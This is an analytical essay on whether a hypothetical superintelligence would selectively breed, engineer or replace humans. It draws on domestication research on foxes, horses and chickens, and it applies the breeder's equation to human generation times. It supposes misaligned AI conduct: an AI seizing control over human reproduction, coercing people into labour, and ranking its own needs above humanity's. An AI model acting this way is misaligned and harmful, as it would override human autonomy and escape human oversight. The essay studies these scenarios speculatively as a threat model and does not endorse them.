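# Would a Superintelligence Breed Humans or Replace Them?

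## What the question is, and what counts as domestication

Over thousands of years wolves became dogs, aurochs became cattle and wild horses became draught horses, largely because people controlled or influenced which animals bred. Some writers think something similar could one day happen to humans, with a superintelligence as the breeder. A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task, including science and engineering. No such system exists so far, so the question is speculative, but evidence can inform parts of it, such as how fast selection changes a population or how much a human worker costs compared with a machine. The narrow question is whether a superintelligence would meet a given need by breeding humans, if humans could meet it.

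Suppose a superintelligence needs to keep the pumps and cables of a large power station in repair. It could breed humans for the work, choosing parents with the steadiest hands and the most placid tempers in each generation until those traits were common. Biologists call this selective breeding. The superintelligence could instead alter humans directly, for example by editing the genes of embryos or putting implants into adults. It could build a substitute, meaning anything that does the same job, such as a repair robot. Or it could neither use nor change humans, and get its power somewhere else. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as versatile as a person), compares this last attitude to the way people treat plankton, which they ignore rather than avoid or fight.

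An AI could combine these options. For example, one that edits embryos might then choose which of the edited people have children. An AI with good robots, though, will often have no further use for humans. An AI could also use people as they are, by paying, persuading or forcing them, but this is an alternative to breeding only as long as unbred humans do the job well enough.

### Control, mutualism or niche

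Breeding and domestication are different, and biologists disagree about how they relate. The most familiar account defines domestication by human control. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) reports that domestic animals are often defined as those whose feeding, safety and reproduction humans control. This fits a dairy herd well but dogs badly, since between 76 and 83 per cent of the world's dogs live outside direct human control. Nor does anyone control the breeding of free-living pigs, which do about 800 million dollars' worth of damage a year in the United States alone. Lord and colleagues also object that the control account wrongly assumes past relationships between people and animals resembled present ones. Today people raise nearly all chickens for food, but the first chickens were junglefowl that came to eat rice.

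In *What is domestication?*, Purugganan (2022) defines domestication as coevolution that arises from a mutualism, a relationship from which both species gain. Each species evolves in response to the other, and one controls the other's fitness (roughly, how many surviving offspring it leaves) and gets resources or services in return. Neither species has to intend this, and the domesticator need not be human, so ants that farm fungus qualify. Purugganan doubts that humans are domesticated, because no other species controlled human fitness while human traits evolved.

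Archaeologists have objected to the part about benefit. Spengler, Tang and colleagues, in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (2025), sorted about fifty published definitions by the conditions they impose. They found nine common conditions and kept two: the change must be heritable, and it must happen to a population rather than a single animal or plant. They argue that if usefulness to humans were a condition, cats and dogs, which probably began as scavengers on rubbish heaps, would not have been domesticated until people found a use for them, even if their genes had already changed. The status of rats would likewise change once people started eating them. They also ask whether acacias that house ants in swollen thorns have domesticated the ants.

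These objections are fair if the aim is to describe evolution. They have less force here, because the question about superintelligence starts from an AI's need for something from humans, and Purugganan's "resources and/or services" describes that relation. Spengler and colleagues instead define domestication as any change over time in a population's heritable traits that results from its dealings with humans. This covers garden weeds, birds at a feeder and, they add, "even yourself". They acknowledge the worry that so broad a term is no longer useful, and reply that its breadth shows the scale of human influence on the planet. With an AI in the human role, though, their definition would settle the question too easily. Almost any long coexistence would change people's heritable traits in some way, so humans would count as domesticated whether or not the AI had ever wanted anything from them.

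Lord and colleagues take a third approach, which distinguishes the process of domestication from the state of being domestic. Neither requires control, intention or usefulness. They define domestication as the evolution of a nonhuman population in response to an anthropogenic niche, meaning an environment that human activity has made. They call a population "domestic" only if it can no longer sustain itself outside that niche, where its deaths would outnumber its births.

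### Four animals

The accounts give different results for particular animals. Purugganan's classifications of dogs, bedbugs and horses in the table follow from the wording of his definition, but he has written explicitly that commensals, animals that live off humans without helping or harming them, are not domesticated.

| Population | Human control of reproduction | Purugganan: control of fitness in return for services | Lord and colleagues: cannot persist outside the human niche |
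|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | A minority | Yes for working breeds, doubtful for free-living scavengers | Domestic |
| House sparrows | No | No | Domestic |
| Bedbugs | No | No, since humans gain nothing | Domestic, probably |
| Horses | Yes, apart from feral herds | Yes | Not domestic |

The bedbug is in the last column because researchers find its populations, including those that live on bats, only in human structures. Lord and colleagues also count body lice, which need clothing, as domestic, but exclude head lice, which need human hair. In *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, Spengler and Oliveira (2026) call the caveat about human structures peculiar and complain that Lord and colleagues admit bedbugs, wrongly adding that they reject body lice.

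The reply's other objections are stronger. Spengler and Oliveira find the scheme too complicated for many scholars to learn, and think it renames what ecologists already call facultative and obligate mutualism (helpful and indispensable partnerships). They also point out that a population's status comes to depend on which other species live around it. Spengler used to see cats living deep in the forests of upstate New York, but coyotes have since returned and such cats are now rare, so successful conservation has made the same cats more "domestic". Lord and colleagues would probably accept this, since they explicitly say that a population's category can change with its surroundings. Horses are a harder case for them. The whole species loses its domestic status because feral horses sustain themselves in places where people have wiped out the large predators, yet house cats keep theirs despite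 self-sustaining populations in the Australian desert.

The draught horse is the central case in a comparison between humans and working animals, so a definition that leaves it out is not enough on its own. It seems sensible to keep the process that Lord and colleagues describe but drop their requirement of total dependence. Domestication is then the evolution of a population over generations in an environment that another species has made, often but not always under that species' control. Selective breeding is one way this can happen.

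### Putting an AI in the domesticator's place

None of the published accounts applies to an AI without changes. Lord and colleagues exclude humans because humans define the anthropogenic niche and so cannot be more or less adapted to it. That reasoning holds for a niche made by humans, but people could be better or worse adapted to one made by a superintelligence. An AI's works might count as indirect human works at first, since people built the AI, but this argument weakens as the system redesigns itself and its surroundings. The definition therefore needs to replace "anthropogenic niche" with "a niche made by another agent" and drop the restriction to nonhuman populations.

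Purugganan's account allows domesticators other than humans, but it requires them to be a species and measures their gain from the mutualism in fitness. An AI is not a biological species and has no biological fitness. So "agent" has to replace "species" here too, and the domesticator's benefit has to mean the furthering of its goals, whether or not human work leads to more copies of it. With these changes, Purugganan's reason for doubting that humans are domesticated becomes a condition that an AI could meet by controlling which humans survive and reproduce.

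Dependence can arise without heritable change. Lord and colleagues note that western honey bees, which nest in hollow trees as well as in buildings, would become domestic if people destroyed their natural habitat and the bees found no other. By the same reasoning, people who could not feed themselves without AI-run farms and power grids would pass the test of dependence within a lifetime, with no change in their genes. Their condition would be serious, but it would not be domestication in the sense used here, which requires heritable change.

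### Taming, enslavement, engineering

Spengler and colleagues describe taming as a non-heritable change in how readily an animal releases stress hormones near humans, and they call it domestication only when the change becomes heritable. Some writing on AI uses "domestication" for changes that are not heritable. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) applies the word to a loss of human agency under AI systems, without any breeding, and describes this loss as an existential risk. A reader commenting on another essay, about AI and human eugenics, points out that conditioning people psychologically would be far quicker than breeding them. Depleting people's agency or conditioning them might be a good way for an AI to get compliant humans, but their children would not inherit the compliance.

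Captivity also differs from domestication. Zoo populations often need new animals from outside to keep up their numbers, and fur-farm foxes breed in cages, but those that escape still thrive in the wild.

Enslavement is the control of people by force or law. A superintelligence that forced people to repair its power station under threat of death would be enslaving them, even if their descendants were born no different from anyone else's. A coercive breeding programme would be both enslavement and selective breeding, so calling something domestication does not imply that it is milder than enslavement.

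Genetic engineering alters DNA directly, while breeding only selects among the variation that parents already carry. Both can produce a population whose inherited traits suit an AI's purposes. The choice of method matters here because the argument about superintelligence is largely about speed and resources.

### Replacing a function is not killing

Much of the writing on this subject says that AI will "replace" humans, which readers can easily take to mean "kill". Replacing humans in a function means getting what they supplied by other means, which leaves open what happens to the humans. A farmer who replaces a plough horse with a tractor may keep the horse for company, turn it loose or send it to the slaughterhouse, depending on things like the price of feed and the farmer's affection for the horse.

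*Keep the Future Human* (2023) comes close to distinguishing the loss of a role from extinction when it warns that machines might replace people "not just in what we do, but in what we are", as architects of civilization. Being architects of civilization is still a role, and people could survive losing it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes the same distinction about power, since humans would no longer be in charge if AI took control but would not necessarily die out.

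Replacement does not make anyone safe either. The essay with the plankton concedes that people have been indifferent to many rainforest species in this way, and that those species are much worse off as a result. An AI that wanted to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere might doom civilization without any ill will. An AI could also have reasons to keep humans, or to disregard them, that are unrelated to their usefulness. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) lists principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold. One is to put its own needs above those of humans, and another is to protect older species in case it lost something it could not recreate. Van Belle says that no empirical evidence supports the list.

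### The argument in four premises

The case against breeding runs as follows.

1. Breeding is slow, because each round of selection takes a generation.
2. Breeding animals paid because people had no better source of what the animals supplied.
3. A superintelligence would have better sources than humans for whatever it needed.
4. If it wanted humans all the same, altering them directly would beat breeding them.

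So a superintelligence with a job to fill would not breed humans for it. This conclusion is about humans' instrumental value, meaning their value as a means to something else. Only the fourth premise concerns whether an AI might want humans for their own sake.

Slowness alone is a weak objection, because a patient AI could run a breeding programme for centuries as a minor project. It becomes a serious one only if the same land, energy and time would yield more in another use, so the first premise depends on the third. The second premise is doubtful as a history of how domestication began. Many populations gradually became domesticated without a breeder directing the process, and Darwin described an "unconscious selection" in which people keep their most valued animals and destroy the rest with no thought of altering the breed. The premise is more plausible as an explanation of why people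 kept breeding oxen and horses for work.

People tend to hold only parts of the argument. *On Controllability of AI* states a strong form of the third premise, that humans would have nothing of value to offer once AI became superintelligent and their slow brains would have no part in any joint control. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a reason to think machines the better source, which is that artificial systems are much easier to edit and duplicate than brains. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a remark that using chips to make better chips is already a far more impressive loop than using people to make better people. The survey also quotes a writer who reverses the analogy and casts AI as the dog. This writer says people bred dogs to serve them and will *make* AI to serve them, so even here making replaces breeding once the technology allows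 it.

On the other side, *Are we the Wolves now?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that an AI might breed humans for docility or for specialised kinds of thinking, creating castes similar to dog breeds. The plankton essay describes indifference as the most likely outcome, but also says that an AI that saw some benefit in humans might "farm" them to some extent.

The LessWrong post predicts domestication, but it also says that a superintelligence with full control over reproduction could use gene editing, artificial wombs and lab-grown eggs or sperm to avoid slow breeding over many generations. These claims match the first and fourth premises, so the remaining dispute is whether the AI would want altered humans at all.

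The Effective Altruism Forum essay questions the third premise with an analogy to bees. Humans could wipe out bees but look after them instead, because pollination is not easy to replace. If humans also had something to offer that was not easy to replace, an AI might cultivate them for it, or keep them in case it turned up later. The essay does not identify a human equivalent of pollination, so the analogy shows only that the third premise could be false. The premise is empirical, and it might hold for ploughing and calculation but fail for something nobody has thought of.

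All four premises are also about a choice. House sparrows came to depend on human settlements without anyone choosing it, and the argument does not rule out humans changing in the same way in a world that an AI had built.

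## How long it takes to change a population by breeding

The first premise of the argument is that breeding is slow. Animal breeders can put a number on this with the breeder's equation, which predicts how far the average of a trait moves when only some members of a population become parents:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the average of the chosen parents and the average of their population. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within that population that comes from additive genetic differences, meaning gene effects that add up and so pass predictably from parent to child. Suppose a population averages 100 on a test of steadiness, the chosen parents average 110, and the heritability is 0.4. Their children will then average about 104 if they grow up in the same conditions as everyone else. The parents' other 6 points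 came from things like upbringing, luck on the day of the test and particular combinations of genes, which their children mostly do not inherit.

Breeders often measure the selection differential in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely a trait varies, and call the result the selection intensity. For a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, it depends only on the fraction of candidates that become parents. If the top half become parents, the intensity is about 0.8, the value in *Prediction of Genetic Resistance for Scrapie in Ungenotyped Sheep*. It is about 1.75 for the top tenth and 2.67 for the top 1 per cent, the value *Genomic selection and genetic gain for nut yield* uses for macadamia trees.

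*Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* divides the gain per generation by the length of the breeding cycle to get the gain per year. For a whole population, this length is the generation interval, the average age of parents when their offspring are born. Breeders can therefore speed up change by using younger parents, but a species that matures late will change slowly however good the breeder is.

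### A human example

Suppose the superintelligence wants people with steadier hands for its power station, steadiness has a heritability of 0.4, and only the steadiest 10 per cent have children. Those parents are about 1.75 standard deviations steadier than average, so each generation moves the average by 0.4 × 1.75, or 0.7 standard deviations. A shift of 3 standard deviations would be very large, since the average person would then be steadier than all but about one in 740 of the original population. It would take just over four generations, or five in practice.

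Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023), in *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years*, estimated that the average generation interval over that period was 26.9 years (30.7 for fathers and 23.2 for mothers). At that rate, five generations would take about 135 years. Their method relies on the fact that the kinds of mutation parents pass on change with the parents' age. They modelled this relationship using 1,247 Icelandic sets of two parents and a child, where they knew the parents' ages, and then applied the model to about 25 million genetic variants of known approximate age.

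Strictly, the equation covers only the first round of selection. Selection changes gene frequencies, and with them the genetic variation that the next round depends on (Hill 2010, *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*). Breeders usually deal with this by assuming that a trait depends on an enormous number of genes with tiny effects. Hill calls the assumption biologically unrealistic but thinks it generally works well enough in practice. Even under this assumption, selection reduces genetic variation through the Bulmer effect. Parents chosen from one end of the distribution resemble one another, so their families differ less than families did before. Accounting for this in the human example lowers the later gains from 0.7 to about 0.6 standard deviations a generation, and the total after five generations is still just above 3.

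The result is more sensitive to other assumptions. The table changes one at a time and uses the simple equation throughout.

| Assumptions | Standard deviations per generation | Generations for a shift of 3 | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: heritability 0.4, top 10% of both sexes, 26.9-year generations | 0.70 | 5 | 135 |
| Heritability 0.2 | 0.35 | 9 | 242 |
| Heritability 0.8 | 1.40 | 3 | 81 |
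| Top 1% of both sexes | 1.07 | 3 | 81 |
| Top 1% of men, top half of women | 0.69 | 5 | 135 |
| Perfect knowledge of each candidate's genetic merit | 1.11 | 3 | 81 |
| 20-year generations | 0.70 | 5 | 100 |
| 15-year generations | 0.70 | 5 | 75 |

The Bulmer effect would add one generation to the rows for low heritability, the top 1 per cent of both sexes, and perfect knowledge. A heritability of 0.8 is realistic for some traits, since Hill reports estimates of about 80 per cent for human height. The row for perfect knowledge shows the most that better measurement could add. A breeder who sees only a candidate's own performance will misjudge some of the genes behind it. Genetic tests aim to remove that error, and removing it entirely would raise the gain from 0.7 to 1.1.

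The starting case would be hard to sustain because, if only a tenth of women have children, each of them needs to have twenty to keep the population the same size. The equation doesn't account for this. Choosing half of the women and 1 per cent of the men gives almost the same selection intensity, but each woman then needs only four children, while each man fathers two hundred. A breeder therefore has good reason to select males much more strictly than females.

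Biology limits how short the generation interval can be. Wang and colleagues estimate averages of 20 to 21 years for the remote ancestors of today's European and Asian populations, so an average of 20 is within the ordinary human range. An average of 15 is close to the biological limit and would mean forcing children to become parents, with the medical dangers of early pregnancy. It would also make selection less accurate for many traits. An AI that wanted good technicians would have to choose parents at 15 by predicting their work at 30, and its poorer choices would cancel some of the time it saved.

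The power station example also involves two traits, steady hands and a placid temper. If they are unrelated and the AI gives them equal weight, the gain in each per generation falls by a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of two), so a shift of 3 in both takes a little over six generations instead of a little over four. Selecting for more traits would slow the change in each one further.

Breeders often select much less strictly than these examples assume. *Genetic Evaluation of Hip Score in UK Labrador Retrievers* uses the actual improvement in the breed's hips to calculate a selection intensity of only 0.27, equivalent to breeding from the best 85 per cent of dogs. At that intensity, a shift of 3 standard deviations would take Labradors about 135 years, even though their generation interval is only 4.3 years. The same shift in a human trait with the same heritability (0.35) would take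 around 860 years. The estimate of 135 years for humans therefore assumes a breeder with very tight control.

### The Siberian foxes

The best-known domestication experiment began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to breed tame foxes at Novosibirsk. According to *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut 1999), he started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia, and selected for tameness alone. Every month, from the age of one month to six or seven months, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. When the foxes reached sexual maturity, at seven or eight months, the team sorted them into classes, from those that fled or bit to those that wagged their tails and whined. In the years before Trut wrote, typically no more than 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females became parents.

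The team did not train the foxes and allowed them only brief contact with people, so that any tameness would be inherited. It also transplanted embryos between tame mothers and mothers from a line it had bred for aggression. In *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, Trut recalls that the pups behaved like their genetic mothers. One aggressive vixen growled at her tame foster pups for running up to people and threw them back into the nest.

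In the sixth generation, some pups began to whimper for attention and lick the experimenters, and the team created an "elite" class for them. Trut's two articles give the following shares of elite foxes.

| Generation | Share of elite foxes |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 30 to 35 | 70–80% |
| 58 (early 2017) | about 70% |

These figures allow a rough check on the breeder's equation. The foxes' selection intensity, averaged over the two sexes, was about 1.7, nearly the same as in the human example. Trut also reports that genes accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to the experimenter. From these two numbers, the equation predicts a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. The real gain can be estimated by assuming that tameness has a bell-shaped distribution and that a fox is elite if it is above some fixed mark.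 If so, the average had to move by about 2.7 standard deviations for the share of elite foxes to rise from 2 to 75 per cent. This took between 24 and 29 generations, so the estimated gain was about 0.1 standard deviations per generation, a sixth of the prediction.

The estimate is crude because it treats whimpering and licking as points on a single scale. The team also crossed its foxes with foxes from commercial farms to avoid inbreeding, which probably diluted the gains. But if human temperament responded as the foxes' did, a shift of 3 standard deviations would take about 30 generations, or 800 years. For such a trait, 135 years seems close to a best case.

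### Where the foxes came from

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) argue in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* that the experiment's foxes were not wild to begin with, contrary to the popular story that ten generations of selection turned wild foxes into something like dogs. They trace the founders to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton had a breeding pair by 1883 and a fox farm by 1887. Earlier attempts to breed foxes in captivity had failed, and captive vixens often ate their young. Experts of the time associated docility with better fertility, and the island's foxes were unusually friendly. In 1928 a fur-trade promoter supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry. Researchers tested the mitochondrial DNA, which passes down the female line, of 24 foxes from the experiment, and all of it came from Canadian foxes.

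On this account, behaviour changed so fast because Belyaev was selecting among differences that already existed in the stock. Lord and colleagues compare two of his other projects. Rats descended from animals that lived close to people changed significantly within 13 generations. River otters caught in the wild mostly failed to breed in captivity, and the team gave up on them. According to Trut, 8 of the 50 otters contributed to the next generation.

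Skull comparisons also suggest that the fur farms, rather than Belyaev's selection for tameness, caused most of the change in shape. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (Kistner, Zink and colleagues, 2021) compared the selected foxes with unselected farm foxes and with wild foxes from eastern Canada and Maine. The difference between the wild skulls and those of either farmed group was about three times the difference between the two farmed groups.

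The objection is mainly to Belyaev's theory that selection for tameness also produces floppy ears and piebald coats. It is a much weaker challenge to the claim that tameness itself responded to selection, and Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes have heritable differences in social development. Trut also stated in 1999 that the founders were tamer than wild foxes. But the objection does change the starting point, because farmers had been breeding these foxes for about 76 years before 1959. If they bred a new generation every year, the experiment's tenth generation was about 86 generations from the wild, rather than ten. In humans, 10 to 86 generations would take about 270 to 2,300 years.

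Where humans would fall in this range depends on the trait. People already live crowded together, follow instructions from strangers and raise children in artificial surroundings, so an AI selecting for docility would probably start with a population more like the farm fox than the otter. If no human had a trait in any degree, selection for it could not begin until a useful mutation appeared, and the calculation of five generations would not apply.

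### Shorter generations in ancient horses

Foxes can breed within a year of birth. Horses take longer, but early breeders seem to have found ways to make them breed sooner. *Widespread horse-based mobility arose around 2200 bce in Eurasia* (Librado, Tressières and colleagues, 2024) analysed 475 ancient horse genomes. Mutations and the reshuffling of chromosomes accumulate with every generation, so they can be used to estimate roughly how many generations separate a horse from a common ancestor. Librado and colleagues compared these counts across horses of known date to estimate how long a generation lasted at different times.

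Horse generations averaged about 7.4 years over the past 15,000 years. Around 2200 to 2100 BCE, the average fell to about 3.5 years, but only in the lineage that gave rise to modern domestic horses. Some of the earliest horses of this lineage also have long stretches of DNA that are identical on both copies of a chromosome. This is a sign of mating between close relatives, which wild horses avoid. Before the lineage expanded, it went through a bottleneck of about 75 generations, when its effective population size (a measure of how many animals contribute genes to the next generation) fell to around 500. It then grew almost fourteenfold within 30 generations. Librado and colleagues conclude that people had taken control of the horses' reproduction.

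Anthony, Trautmann and Heyd (2026), in *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding*, reply that short generations might well mean more intensive production, but need not mean controlled breeding. Herders who want more foals can breed from younger mares without choosing a stallion for each one. Thoroughbreds and Quarter Horses, among the most tightly controlled breeds today, have the longest generations of the modern horses in the data, possibly because owners keep champions breeding for many years. Anthony and colleagues also argue that selection started much earlier. Genetic modelling dates the start of selection on a gene related to fear to around 3000 BCE, and perhaps as early as 3500 to 3400 BCE, about 680 generations ago.

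Generation length alone seems to be poor evidence of control. Horses at Botai, a settlement in Kazakhstan from around 3500 BCE, had similarly short generations but show no close-kin mating, and Anthony and colleagues suggest that people there were simply raising a lot of horses for meat. The later lineage does show close-kin mating, which is evidence of control that doesn't depend on generation length.

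The two groups disagree less about speed. Both accept that the generation interval of horses roughly halved when demand was high. A similar cut would bring the human average to about 13 years, near or below the age at which many people can first have children. An AI would therefore have less room to shorten human generations than Bronze Age herders had with horses.

### Chickens bred for meat

Broilers, the chickens raised for meat, show how much sustained commercial selection can change a trait. Researchers have kept some strains unselected since 1957 to compare with later birds. According to *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude*, a 1957 bird weighed 0.90 kilograms at 56 days and a 2005 bird weighed 4.20 kilograms, and the 2005 bird needed about a third less feed per gram gained. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* reports that the modern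 bird reached 1.8 kilograms in 32 days, while the 1957 strain took more than 100.

These gains happened within one human lifetime, over around 48 generations if we assume that a broiler generation takes about a year. Humans take decades to reproduce, so the same number of generations would take about 1,300 years.

Sosa-Madrid, Maniatis and colleagues (2023), in *Genetic Variance Estimation over Time in Broiler Breeding Programmes*, followed a commercial broiler population for 23 years and found that its genetic variance fluctuated but did not decline overall. Particular traits may still reach physical limits, and *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* argues that broilers are close to one. Selection has also made the birds' muscles grow faster than the hearts and lungs that supply them with oxygen, which can lead to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the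 abdomen that kills some of the fastest-growing birds. An AI that selected this hard for one human trait would probably have to slow down to deal with comparable problems.

### Did domestication take thousands of generations?

The table divides the age of each domestic population by a typical generation interval, then converts the number of generations into human years at 26.9 years each. This tests the common assumption that an AI would need thousands of human generations to repeat the whole history of domestication, which makes breeding sound hopelessly slow.

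| Population | Start | Generation interval (years) | Generations so far | The same number in human years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | About 15,000 years ago | 4.3 | 3,500 | 94,000 |
| Cattle | At least 7,500 years ago | 5.5 | 1,370 | 37,000 |
| Horses | About 4,200 years ago | 7.4 | 570 | 15,000 |
| Siberian foxes | 1959 | 1 | 58 | 1,600 |

These figures are rough. The start date for dogs is a conventional round number, and their generation interval comes from the pedigree Labradors, although free-living dogs may well reproduce younger. The date for cattle is when domestic cattle had reached the steppes north of the Black Sea, according to Anthony and colleagues, so their domestication began earlier. The generation interval for cattle is a value that *Effect of errors in pedigree on the accuracy of estimated breeding value* assumes for a Korean beef breed. Dating horse domestication from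 3500 BCE, as Anthony and colleagues would prefer, adds about 180 generations.

Trut reports 30 to 35 fox generations by 1999 and 58 by 2017. That would be more than one generation a year between those dates, so the later figure is probably a count of breeding seasons. The conversion to human years depends on the assumed length of a human generation. Trut remarks that 43 human generations ago was the High Middle Ages, but 43 generations of 26.9 years each go back to the ninth century.

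Even so, the claim of thousands of generations fits only dogs. By these figures, cattle have had a little over one thousand generations, and horses only hundreds.

A larger problem is that the table counts every generation up to the present, including those in which nobody was selecting for anything. The age of a lineage is therefore a poor guide to how long a given change took. *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere* compares chicken leg bones from sites across London. From Roman times until 1340, the bones were about as wide as those of wild junglefowl. They then widened until about 1650 and stayed much the same until 1900. At six weeks old, a modern broiler can have a shinbone twice as wide as an adult junglefowl's. Most of the increase therefore happened in the twentieth century, after Londoners had kept much smaller chickens for well over a thousand years.

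The share of foxes classed as elite rose from 2 to 18 per cent in four generations, which would take about 110 years in humans. The behaviour of Belyaev's rats changed within 13 generations (about 350 years in humans). The horse bottleneck, when selection on temperament and on a gene linked to endurance seems to have intensified, lasted about 75 generations (about 2,000 years in humans).

The premise that breeding is slow is therefore true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the history of dogs might suggest. Under strict control, an AI could probably move one measurable and fairly heritable trait a long way in one to three centuries, or in about eight if the trait responded as tameness did in the foxes. Making humans as different from their ancestors as dogs are from wolves would take much longer, because many traits would have to change together, and some may not yet vary in a useful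 direction. The change in the human example would still take two generations, or 30 years, under the most favourable values (a heritability of 0.8, selection of the top 1 per cent of both sexes and 15-year generations).

The delay also forces the breeder to predict what it will need. People who bred calm horses could be fairly confident that their grandchildren would want calm horses too. A superintelligence would have to predict which human traits it would still need a century or more later, after improving its own machines in the meantime.

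## Why people bred animals, and what happened when machines could do the work

The argument's second premise is that breeding animals was worthwhile because people had no better source of what the animals supplied. This is much truer of some things animals supplied than of others.

### Traction, food and company

Traction, the pulling of ploughs and carts, is the clearest example of work for which people bred animals because they had no cheaper alternative. For most of the history of farming, farmers could use oxen, horses, mules or other people to pull a plough. Windmills and water wheels were strong enough but could not move across a field, and the steam ploughs of the nineteenth century were too big and expensive for most farms. In *Reshaping the Landscape*, a history of the American tractor, Olmstead and Rhode (2001) estimate that a mature farm horse needed about three acres of cropland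 a year for its feed. Between 1880 and 1920, draught animals on and off farms ate the produce of roughly 27 per cent of the cropland that Americans harvested. People probably would not have given up so much land if they had had a cheaper way to pull things.

People did have other ways to get food. They could hunt, fish and gather, as all humans did before farming, and later they could grow plants. Herds provided regular milk, which hunting could not, and turned grass and scraps into something people could eat. But farming was not clearly a better source of food overall. Lord and colleagues point out that it gave people more carbohydrates, worse teeth and shortages of vitamins and minerals, and that measles most likely came from a cattle virus. They mention these costs to show how hard it is to prove that people gained from domestication.

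Companionship doesn't fit the premise well. The obvious alternative to a dog's company is another person's, and people in villages had plenty of that. Those who kept dogs for company presumably did so because they wanted a dog, not because they could find nothing better. For them the dog had final value, meaning they wanted it for its own sake, whatever work it also did.

### Chickens in the rice fields

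A bigger problem for the premise is that people mostly did not choose early domestication as an investment. Some animals first moved into human environments by themselves, a route archaeologists call the commensal pathway. Others began as prey that hunters gradually came to manage as herds. People set out to domesticate a wild animal for a purpose only in some cases, mostly later ones. The archaeozoologist Jean-Denis Vigne, in Popular Science's *Why The Heck Do Animals Live In Our Houses?*, describes domestication as an especially strong ecological interaction that human intentions later reinforced. *Unravelling domestication*, the introduction to a journal's theme issue, adds that farming arose separately in forests, deserts and mountains, among very different cultures, and that no single cause can explain every case.

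Chickens are a good example of the commensal pathway. Peters, Lebrasseur and colleagues (2022), in *The biocultural origins and dispersal of domestic chickens*, reviewed reports of chicken bones from about 600 sites in 89 countries. Many earlier claims were based on pheasant bones, or on chicken bones that had slipped into older layers of soil. The earliest domestic chickens they accept are from Ban Non Wat in Thailand, from about 1650 to 1250 BCE. Over 95 per cent of the bird bones there belong to the chicken's genus, although the inhabitants could have caught many other kinds of bird. An unusually high share of the bones come from young birds.

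Rice farming had reached the region by about 2000 BCE. The farmers relied on rain and left fields fallow between crops, so scrub grew up beside the grain. This suited the wild red junglefowl, which already gathered to eat the seeds that bamboo drops in occasional mass flowerings. The fields, stored grain and villagers' leftovers gave the birds a similar glut all year round. With so much food, a large clutch of eggs was less of a handicap, and cocks that fought for territory probably did worse than those that tolerated neighbours. Peters and colleagues suggest that these pressures changed the birds over many generations and made it easier for them to live in villages, without anyone having to choose which birds bred.

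The main evidence for this is that rice and chickens appear in the same places at about the same time, but the match is imperfect. Cereal farming also reached the ranges of two other subspecies of junglefowl, where archaeologists have not found early domestic chickens. The Yangtze region had rice by 4000 to 3000 BCE but no chickens until about 1000 BCE. Peters and colleagues attribute this delay to the region's small flooded paddies, which offered junglefowl less of the mixed field and scrub they like.

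People were also slow to treat chickens as food. Lord and colleagues write that this took more than 500 years, a figure they take from *Redefining the timing and circumstances of the chicken's introduction to Europe* (Best, Doherty and colleagues, 2022), a study of places that chickens reached after being domesticated elsewhere. Best and colleagues radiocarbon-dated 23 supposedly early bones and found that 18 were younger than the layers they came from, including some from after 1950. With the dates corrected, chickens had been in Britain for 700 to 800 years before people there ate them regularly. In Italy and the Levant the delay was several centuries.

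Most of the earliest chicken remains found in Britain are whole birds that were buried, with no marks of butchery. One hen had survived a broken leg, possibly because someone looked after her. Julius Caesar wrote that the Britons thought it wrong to eat chickens and kept them for pleasure. Best and colleagues suggest that people saw these rare birds as exotic, and that the Romans later made them popular as food.

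This evidence doesn't show why people in Thailand first tolerated junglefowl, and the many young birds at Ban Non Wat are consistent with people eating them early on. But it does show that people kept chickens for centuries, and carried them across a continent, for reasons other than food.

### Restating the premise

If this account is right, no early rice farmer weighed breeding junglefowl against other ways of getting eggs, so the second premise cannot explain how chickens became domestic. The usefulness of an animal or plant today is weak evidence that anyone planned it. Lord and colleagues cite an analysis of ancient grain in which larger grains seem to have evolved because seedlings competed in crowded fields, not because farmers selected for yield.

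So the argument covers only deliberate domestication. Its second premise is easier to defend as the claim that, once animals were living with people, people kept and improved them for a particular function as long as they had nothing that did the job better. This version does not require anyone to have planned to domesticate the animals, and it leaves out those that people kept for their own sake.

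Chickens fit the restated premise reasonably well. In *Archaeological and molecular evidence for ancient chickens in Central Asia*, Peters, Richter and colleagues (2024) report finding eggshell at sites dating from about 400 BCE to 1220 CE. A wild hen raises one brood a year, from a clutch of fewer than six eggs. The team found shells in most of the archaeological layers and contexts it examined, which would be surprising if hens had laid for only a short season. It suggests that hens by then laid for much of the year, and that hens that laid more eggs helped make the chicken an important food across the ancient world. The team cannot tell how long the laying season was. It is also unclear whether people wanted eggs because hens laid more, or hens laid more because people who wanted eggs kept the most productive ones. In either case, the economic reason for keeping chickens became important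 long after domestication had begun.

### Horses and tractors

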